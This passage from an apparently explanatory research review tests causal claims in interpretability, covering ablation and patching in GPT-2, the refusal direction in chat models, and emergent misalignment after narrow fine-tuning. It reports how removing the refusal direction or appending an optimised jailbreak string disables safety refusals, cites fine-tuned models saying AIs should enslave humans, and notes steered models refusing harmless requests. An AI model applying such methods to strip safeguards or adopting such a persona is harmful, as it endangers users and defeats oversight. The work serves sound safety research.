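- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would count it double.
- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output adds it.

On input 1 the units have values (1, 0, 1), and on input 5 they have values (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ along this direction only because of unit 1, but the patch divides the change between both units and produces (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched unit 3. But unit 2 is always 0 in a normal run, so the patch changed the output through a route that the network does not use.

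Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They searched automatically for a direction that would make the model act as if Mary and John had swapped places in the sentence. They ran the search in one layer that, according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, contributes little to the task. At least three quarters of that layer's dimensions cannot affect anything later in the model, so the team could split the direction into a connected and a disconnected part.

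| What they patched | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half the gap. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, as the toy network would suggest. The same search found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Patching that direction reduced the gap by 140.7%, reversing the model's preference on average, and patching its connected part alone still reduced it by 127.5%. Patching can therefore find a genuine route, but a successful patch isn't enough to show that it has found one.

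Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that unit 3, the route that the toy network uses, also fails the test for disconnected parts. Patching only the connected part of unit 3 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that patching the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a sign that the search for a direction failed. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a smaller shift matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer.

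The reply shows that the test can give false positives, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is inconclusive. The result for the whole layer, which does not depend on that test, is good evidence that the layer normally does little to communicate the names' positions. Both sides can accept that the patch changes the output. The patch is sufficient for a partial effect, but that does not show how the unpatched model produces its answer.

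### When every patch works and no ablation does

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no part of the model compensates for another. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that in some idealised models, patching any single component reverses a decision, but removing just one never does.

One such model answers yes if a total is positive and no if it is negative. Three components each add 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and the rest of the model always adds 0.5. The total is 3.5 on A and −1 on B.

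| Change to the run on prompt B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch in one component from A | +0.5 | Yes |
| Remove one component | −0.5 | No |
| Remove all three | +0.5 | Yes |

A patch measures how much a component's contribution differs between the two prompts, which is 1.5 here, while an ablation measures how much the component contributes on the prompt being tested, which is only 0.5 in size. Changing the answer on B takes a shift of more than 1, so every patch succeeds and every single ablation fails. Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the other in general.

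The proof assumes that contributions add up and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. Khemais tested whether the disagreement occurs in practice by training small language models on an artificial value-lookup task. In one model, patching a single component changed the answer in 85% of cases, but the model still answered 57% of the prompts correctly when that component was ablated. The ablation did real damage, so this is a milder version of the theorem's extreme case. The idealised model's predictions were less accurate for trained models whose components interacted more strongly.

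### Backups or counterweights

Wang and colleagues' word "backup" suggests a part that starts working only when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed instead that a part which seems to switch on after an ablation may have been counteracting the removed part all along. With the removed part gone, this opposition weakens, which looks like repair. They call such a part a counterweight.

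An ordinary ablation cannot separate these accounts, because it compares only two states, with the part and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal from two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, in steps. They used pairs of sentences with the names exchanged and set the heads to values between those from the two sentences. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway and favours neither name, and −1 is the signal for the wrong name. At each dose they measured how much a later head contributed to the right answer. A head that waits for a failure should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

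$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $a$ is its contribution at dose 0 and the slope $\gamma$ is negative, so that it helps more as the name movers' signal weakens.

Ten heads in the circuit sit in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven of them followed a line, all with negative slopes. Several of the seven were backup heads, but 10.7, the negative head that had reversed its effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment, had by far the steepest slope. In four larger models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 internal directions also followed lines. Of these, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it.

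These results are good evidence that much of the apparent repair is a gradual response already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that this response is exactly linear. When Ahmad and colleagues tested their lines at doses between those used for fitting, a slightly curved line predicted the new measurements better in the larger models. The GPT-2 test covers only ten heads, and leaving out the normal dose changes which of them pass. A negative slope also does not show that a head opposes the right answer in normal use, since a helpful head could become more helpful.

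The choice between the two accounts has a limited effect on a repair argument, because on either one the behaviour survives the removal of its main cause. On the counterweight account, though, researchers could look for the parts likely to respond before they remove anything. In the larger models, parts tended to respond more strongly when their weights aligned more closely with the output of the part that the team disturbed.

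### Controls

Removing suspected parts together (joint ablation) can reveal backups, but only if researchers choose the right sets. Wang and colleagues' circuit looked complete when tested on random sets, and only a deliberate search for bad cases exposed the gaps.

A large enough change to a model's activations may disrupt almost any behaviour, so researchers can compare their chosen direction with random ones, removing or adding the same amount each time. If the random directions have a similar effect, the result is little evidence that the chosen one is special. This control would not catch the error that Makelov and colleagues describe, because a direction found by searching for an effect will usually have a larger effect than a random one. A stricter check is to run the same search in a part of the model that should not affect the behaviour, and see whether it finds an effective direction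 there too.

A claim that a component is necessary is stronger if it holds under zero, average and replacement ablation. If the methods disagree, they may be removing different information. Average ablation can also produce unusual activations. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that setting head 9.6 to its average would push it outside its normal range for 40% of their sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

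Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and they also tested prompts outside that set. Their account implies that the model finds the answer by ignoring the repeated name, so they inserted a sentence that repeated Mary as well, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then wrongly preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The test supports their account of repeated names, but it also involved behavior outside the circuit they had mapped, because some heads now responded to the second Mary. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for the circuit, adds that nobody has systematically tested the circuit on natural text or checked whether removing it damages unrelated abilities.

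## The refusal direction

Many safety arguments depend on a model refusing dangerous requests, and researchers have put refusal through the same tests as GPT-2 small's choice between Mary and John. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They claimed that in each model a single direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". In the strict sense, this would mean that the model never refuses without the direction and always refuses with it.

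### How the team found and tested the direction

The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the activations for each group. The candidate direction is the difference between the two averages,

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the same direction scaled to length one. The team removed it by ablation and added it by steering, at the full strength of $r$.

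$$\text{Remove: } h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{Add: } h' = h + r$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (4, 0). Removing the direction turns a harmful request's activation of (5, 2) into (0, 2), and adding it turns a harmless request's (0, 3) into (4, 3). Arditi has noted that in real models too, most harmless requests have a value near zero along the direction, so removal gives a harmful request a value that is common among harmless ones.

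The team then tested each model on 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to write harmful text, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

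Removing the refusal direction did little other damage, so it is unlikely that refusals stopped only because the models had broken down. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, although two models lost more. But on a test of common misconceptions, every model's score fell, by 1 to 6 points.

The way Arditi and colleagues chose the direction limits what their tests show. They computed a different candidate for each layer at several positions in the text. They discarded candidates that did not induce refusal in a small trial, then picked the one whose removal reduced refusal most. The final tests used new requests, so the effect is real, but they show only that at least one such direction exists. The team calls the work "more of an existence proof".

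The trial also set a low bar for sufficiency. A candidate direction passed if adding it made the answer, on average, more likely than not to begin with a refusal. The direction chosen for Llama-3 8B had an average score equivalent to a refusal probability above 99.9%, while the one chosen for Llama-3 70B passed with the equivalent of about 53%.

Counting refusals is difficult. The team searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful, but the two measures can disagree. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another began by refusing to help someone break into a laboratory and then outlined how to do it.

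### A system prompt can restore safe behaviour

The same paper provides some of the best evidence against strict necessity. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from six models and gave them 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to misuse. They ran the test with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request.

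| Model, with the direction removed | Harmful answers, default system prompt | Harmful answers, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 7 of the 159 requests when it had the system prompt and to 100 when it didn't. Some of the other 152 answers under the system prompt may have been harmless replies rather than refusals, but either way the model withheld the harmful content without the direction.

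Under its system prompt, the intact Llama-2 70B gave no harmful answers, so the direction was necessary for 7 of 159 safe responses, and PN, the graded measure of necessity, is 0.04. Without the prompt, PN is 0.63 if the intact model would also have given no harmful answers. The two conditions use the same direction, model and requests, and differ only in the text before the request.

The Llama-2 prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The wording alone does not explain the difference, because even with the Llama-2 prompt, the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers to more than 75% of requests. Across 12 system prompts, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to an average of 30% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 77% and 6 points for Qwen 7B. Llama-2 may have a second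 mechanism by which instructions produce safe behaviour, but the team did not look for one. They extracted the directions from requests without a system prompt, which may be why they missed whatever the prompt adds.

### Many parts write to the same direction

A direction differs from a part such as an attention head because many parts can add to the same direction. Before the 2024 paper, Arditi and a colleague had looked for the parts that produce refusal in Llama-2 7B. Copying the outputs of six attention heads from a harmful request into a harmless one made the model refuse. But when they disabled the heads they had found, or replaced their outputs with outputs from a harmless request, the model still strongly refused harmful requests. They concluded that the heads were sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary for it, and that the model had other pathways to refusal. Backup heads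 produce the same pattern in the Mary and John circuit.

The pair could still stop the refusals by averaging the signal that these heads produced and subtracting it from the model's activations. Both results make sense if several parts of the model add a similar signal to the residual stream, because removing one part leaves the signal from the others, while subtracting the shared signal counteracts all of them. The direction could therefore be close to necessary even though no single head that contributes to it is.

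A 2026 replication tested whether the same holds for layers. It compared three ways of removing the direction from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on 100 harmful requests.

| What the experiment removed | Requests no longer refused |
|---|---|
| One layer's direction, from every layer | 97% |
| Each layer's own direction, from that layer | 97% |
| The same, but leaving the first method's source layer alone | 98% |

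The few remaining "refusals" were errors by the phrase search, which flagged, for example, the "cannot" in "cannot be overstated". Adding the direction made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests. The write-up concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

The third row shows only that an experimenter can stop refusal without intervening at that one layer, since the other 31 interventions are enough. The experiment did not test leaving out any other layer. In the either-part model, redundancy would mean that the layer could sustain refusal alone. The row does not show this, because the experiment removed the direction both before and after that layer. Arditi reports that removal matters only in a narrow band of layers in his own tests, so refusal may depend on that band even if no single layer within it is essential.

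The replication also found that adding the direction is sufficient for meaningful refusal only within a range of strengths. When the experimenter rescaled the direction and added it too strongly, the model answered every request by repeating the word "prohibited".

### Several directions can pass both tests

Two directions can both pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency. A hypothetical model refuses whenever the sum of two signals exceeds 1.5. Each signal is 1 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. Removing either signal on a harmful request lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the refusal stops. Adding 2 to either signal on a harmless request causes a refusal. A researcher who found only one of the signals would see it pass both tests and might conclude that it controls refusal by itself.

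The example relies on adding more of the signal than a harmful request normally produces. This is a realistic concern, because the team's own addition changes the activations at every position in the text, which Arditi calls "fairly strong".

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random direction instead of averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

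They then looked for whole regions of directions that worked. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they considered every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. These combinations form a cone. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested what happened when they removed each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

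Many directions affect refusal, but they do not all control it equally well. As the number of dimensions in a cone grew, more of the directions sampled from it worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions might still act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that removing one of two perpendicular directions could weaken the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several independent directions, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last.

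Removing several of the independent directions together from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction. In contrast, combining directions computed from average activations in different layers did not increase the effect. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute to refusal in partly different ways.

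The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for separate directions. The team trained all its directions towards the same example answers, which it had produced using the original direction. It acknowledges that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Even so, the results show that a direction can pass both tests without being the only one that does, which rules out one reading of the 2024 claim.

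### Harmful requests and refused requests

The difference between the two groups' average activations is confounded. One group contains harmful requests that the model refuses, and the other contains harmless requests that it answers, so the difference could reflect recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their "refusal direction" might represent a concept such as harm or danger.

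Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions. The separation depends on where researchers measure. *HARC* (2026) explains that the refusal direction comes from activations after the user's instruction has ended, when the model is about to reply, while the harmfulness direction comes from activations at the last token of the instruction.

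Zhao and colleagues found that steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. They also found that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless. Similarly, pressing the test button on a smoke alarm is enough to make it sound but doesn't show whether it can detect smoke.

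Results from Gemma-2-9B suggest that the confounding is serious. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared harmless requests that the model wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. Because both groups are harmless, the difference should reflect refusal more than harm. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual one, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Wrongly refused requests are scarce and gave a less stable direction, but directions from different samples of them still had a similarity of 0.77 with each other. Much of what researchers call the refusal direction may therefore reflect the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

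### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 2024 request sets consisted of harmful and harmless requests, but models also decline for reasons other than harm. A text-only model may decline to draw a portrait, answer a question about its childhood, or translate a document the user did not include. Joad and colleagues collected 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Most concerned safety or content policy. Four concerned requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or that treated the model as human, and one concerned harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The researchers computed a direction for each kind in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights.

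The directions differed between kinds of request. In Gemma, the directions for two kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity reached 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, and fell to about zero between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, since repeated samples of the same kind gave similarities of 0.95 or more.

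A similarity of 0.5 suggests that two refusal directions have a good deal in common, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero. But some of the similarity may come from the shared comparison set, because for ten of the 11 kinds of refusal the team subtracted the average of the same harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless set were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5.

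Steering along nearly any of the directions caused refusal. The test set contained equal numbers of requests that the intact model had refused and answered, so the refusal rate without steering was 50%. At the strengths in the main results, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the team added. The clearest exception was Qwen with the direction for incomplete requests, where the refusal rate stayed at 50%.

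The direction did affect the reason the models gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it answered a question about stealing from an old lady by saying that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand. All of Gemma's refusals under the first direction cited the model's limitations, but Llama and Qwen more often cited safety. A test that records only whether the model refused would miss these differences.

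Removing a direction separated the kinds of request more clearly than adding one did. The team removed a single direction derived from safety requests, then gave each model 47 requests of each kind. The table shows how many requests the models still refused for seven of the kinds.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
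| Other safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Unanswerable | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Joad and colleagues put the refusal left in the last four rows at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though several of the Llama and Qwen figures are lower. The Gemma column is the most reliable because the team chose requests that the intact Gemma had refused. They reused these requests for the other two models, which might have answered some of them even when intact. In Gemma, the safety direction was necessary for all 47 refusals of hate speech but only 55% of refusals of requests that treat the model as human.

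### The case for a shared component

But the same Gemma figures are evidence against a separate mechanism for each kind of refusal. Removing a direction derived from safety requests ended more than half of the refusals that had little to do with safety.

Joad and colleagues argue that the 11 kinds of refusal share a substantial core. They tested whether one direction could stop refusals of every kind. Most directions taken from a single kind failed, and in Gemma none stopped more than 14% of refusals. But a direction that the paper describes as a mixture of all the kinds stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

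Those three figures are among the team's best. In the appendix, simple mixtures averaged only 27% to 46% over repeated random samples of requests. How well a direction works therefore depends heavily on the examples used to find it, and one direction's failure is poor evidence that no better one exists. The successes show that a single direction can affect most refusals of many kinds, but not necessarily all kinds equally. The direction that ended 81% of Gemma's refusals ended 97% of those about safety and content but only 41% of the rest.

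Sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into thousands of simpler features, also provide evidence for a core. For each kind of refusal, the team listed the 1,000 features in Gemma that best separated refused requests from answered ones. In each of the three layers they examined, any two lists shared at least 731 features. Part of the overlap may again come from the shared set of harmless requests. But steering with an average of ten refusal features produced refusals much as the original directions had, while random features had a much weaker effect.

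A shared core with additions for particular kinds of refusal fits these results better than one universal direction or 11 unrelated ones. It also explains why steering makes refusal look simpler than it is. Adding any of the directions also adds some of the core, which may be enough to cause a refusal, but removing one direction can leave other contributions to refusal in place.

### An intact direction is not a safeguard

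The evidence strongly supports a critic who argues that a model is vulnerable. Removing the direction is enough to disable most safety refusals in the settings where it works. The existence of other directions does not weaken this argument, because an attacker needs only one. The argument applies to models whose weights or activations an attacker can change, and these experiments covered open models of at most 72 billion weights, not the leading proprietary ones. The effect also depends on context, as the Llama-2 results under a system prompt show.

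Conversely, a developer might argue that a model will stay safe as long as nobody tampers with its refusal direction. This safeguard argument requires the intact direction to be sufficient for refusing every dangerous request, which no experiment that removes the direction can establish.

Jailbreaks provide direct counterexamples. Arditi and colleagues added an optimised string of text to the end of 128 harmful requests to an unmodified Qwen 1.8B. The string stopped the refusals, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless request. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added string. This was one string in one small model, but one case is enough to show that a model can keep the direction in its weights and still fail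 to use it.

Even an ordinary change of format can have a similar effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two unmodified models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused some of the questions when they had to answer in their own words, but almost never refused when they had to choose a letter from four options. In the multiple-choice format, they answered correctly about as often on the questions they had refused as on the others.

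In Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model usually refused had a similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction in open form, but less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The difference was much smaller in the other model, Qwen3-8B. Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the attention heads in Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. This raised the probability of the answer opening with a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, so competition from choosing a letter explains some of the missing refusals but probably not all.

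These cases suggest that defenders should care more about whether dangerous requests reliably activate the refusal direction than about whether the direction exists. *HARC* takes this approach by fine-tuning models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions throughout the request and the reply. The aim is to make it harder for a jailbreak to suppress them before the model starts to write. Testing whether such training is sufficient requires attacks designed against the new model rather than further ablations of the old direction.

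Arditi has suggested that a monitor could also detect harmful requests by looking for the direction across the whole prompt. These models process text from left to right, so a string added after a harmful request cannot change the activations within the request, where the direction remains strong. The monitor could catch every dangerous request only if each one activates the direction somewhere. The multiple-choice questions are a reason to doubt this, but Epifantsev and colleagues measured only one position near the end of each prompt, so a monitor that checked the whole question might still catch them.

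## The direction behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. Before fine-tuning, it gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

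Training on the same insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Emergent misalignment also differs from the way ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training, because the insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests.

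The 2026 studies below measure misalignment in similar ways. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or higher for coherence.

### A villain in the activations

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes that emergent misalignment comes from the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate during its original training on text, which include villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too.

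The team used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen after harmful fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

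Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 with a simpler method. They subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models more aligned. Researchers had used the same two tests on the refusal direction.

Subtracting a direction is a weaker test of necessity than ablating it, because subtraction can push the activation far below zero and suppress a behaviour that has some other cause. Similarly, coffee can wake someone even if a pill, rather than a lack of coffee, made them drowsy. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that misalignment can arise in several ways. Many of their ten features concern sarcasm. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, while one sarcasm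 feature did increase falsehoods.

### Transplanting and ablating the direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran both tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing every weight. They then computed a direction from the misaligned and aligned answers, much as Soligo's team had, and added it to a model that shared only its original training with the first, so the recipient's own fine-tuning could not explain the result.

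After this transplant, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, against about 1.1% with random directions of the same size. The 2.83% is an average over three training runs. A fourth run produced only one misaligned answer among 251, too few to compute a direction. The misaligned answers covered all eight test questions. On 20 new questions, 6.3% of answers were misaligned, against 3.4% with a random direction.

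The transplant shows partial sufficiency. Adding the direction more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers, but the rate stayed below 3%, and PS, the graded measure of sufficiency, is only about 0.02. The result also depends on which model receives the direction. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to the ordinary instruction-tuned model, none of 800 answers was misaligned.

For the ablation, they needed a model with more misalignment to remove. Full fine-tuning on the insecure code had produced almost none (0.3%, against 3.4% with LoRA), so they used a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left the rate at about 22%. The direction was therefore partly necessary. Under the assumptions given earlier, PN is 0.54, so about half of the misaligned answers depended on it.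 Ablating it at every layer brought the rate down to 3.1%, but the answers also became less coherent, so general damage to the model may explain some of that fall.

The transplant test used a direction from insecure code, while the ablation test used one from medical advice. The similarity between the two directions was only 0.27 after a correction for what most activations have in common. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model did not reduce misalignment, and adding the medical direction to the base model had a clear effect only at the highest strength. The experiments therefore do not show that any one direction is both necessary and sufficient, even partially, for misalignment in the same model. Drake and Eberstadt describe a family of partly overlapping directions.

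### Directions that cause misalignment but are not needed for it

Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector without using a misaligned model. They told the ordinary model to act evil in some prompts and ethical in others, and took the difference between its average activations on the two sets of prompts. The table compares this vector with the other directions.

| Direction | Misaligned answers when added to the ordinary model | Misaligned answers when ablated from the medical model |
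|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.0% |
| Random | 0% | About 22% |
| From the insecure-code model | 0% | No reduction |
| Independent persona vector | 11.5% | 27.3% |
| Medical model's own | – | 10.1% |

The independent vector caused far more misalignment than the insecure-code direction did, yet ablating it did not reduce misalignment. It behaves like one part of the either-part model of refusal, in which each part can trigger refusal but refusal survives without it. However, the ablation was not an ideal test, because the 27.3% comes from ablating the vector at the model's last layer, after almost all of the computation was done. Ablating it at every layer destroyed the model's coherence. Drake and Eberstadt therefore do not claim that the vector is necessary.

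The same separation appears in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. One feature made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, although harmful fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Random features almost never had an effect. But the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best to subtract. In two of the four models, subtracting the top feature did not reliably repair versions fine-tuned on different subjects. In one of those two, subtracting a different feature reduced misalignment to about 1%. A developer who chooses a direction because steering with it has a large effect may therefore remove the wrong one.

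### Steering away during training

If a direction promotes misalignment, pushing the model away from it during training seems a natural precaution. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the medical direction from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on the bad medical advice, then tested the model without the subtraction.

| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
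|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

Misalignment rose in all three training runs at each size. The random directions never raised it, so the rise was specific to the persona direction.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push. Suppose that fitting the medical data requires a value of 3 along the direction. If the researchers subtract 2 at every step, the weights must produce 5 for the result to be 3. When the subtraction stops, the value rises to 5.

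The same account predicts that adding the direction during training should do no harm, since the weights then need to supply less of it. Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used this method to keep models from picking up unwanted traits. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, 0.50% of answers were misaligned, the same as without it, although that rate was already too low to fall much. A direction that induces misalignment in a finished model may not induce it when added during training.

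Ablating the direction during training worked better than subtracting it, at least on insecure code. With LoRA, about 5% of answers were misaligned without ablation. Ablating the direction throughout training reduced this to between 0.8% and 1.6% in three runs, while ablating random directions left it at 4.4% to 6.0%.

Either the data or the operation could explain why one intervention helped and the other backfired. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the data made the difference, because the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, which the model can learn in another way, but is part of what the model learns from openly harmful medical advice. The operations also differ. Training can offset a subtraction by changing the weights to produce a larger value along the direction, but ablation sets that value to zero whatever the weights produce. Comparing both operations on the same data,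 with the same training method, would help to decide between the two explanations.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) offers the second explanation and makes the stronger claim that a single structure is "necessary and sufficient" for broad misalignment. Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on each response twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf used these differences to build a subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers.

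| Experiment | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% remain |
| Remove it only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer misaligned answers | 1.6% more |
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | None |

The first row tests whether misalignment needs the subspace to form, and the second tests whether misalignment that has already formed needs it to appear. Already formed misalignment mostly does not need the subspace, or at least this way of removing the subspace mostly fails to stop it. Nadaf claims necessity only for formation.

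Even that claim is uncertain, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. If the model never learned to give that advice, we would not expect it to become more broadly misaligned. Training on good advice still worked with the subspace removed, but Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence, since the same alignment scores measure both outcomes.

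The random control is also weaker than it looks. Activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, so a random four-dimensional subspace holds on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace may hold much more, in which case removing it disturbs the model more. The control shows that removing four random dimensions is not enough to eliminate misalignment, but Nadaf did not test whether misalignment would remain after removing an unrelated subspace that holds as much squared length as the persona subspace. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction linked to the model's normal assistant character, but removing only the part outside that direction still gave 0% misalignment, which strengthens the evidence.

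The evidence for sufficiency is better, because misalignment rose steadily with the dose while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. But at the highest usable dose, more than half of the answers were still not misaligned. The 45.4% rate also can't be compared with Drake and Eberstadt's 2.83%, because the questions and judges differed. Nadaf notes that the choice of questions matters a lot, since Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

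### Monitoring, repair and prevention

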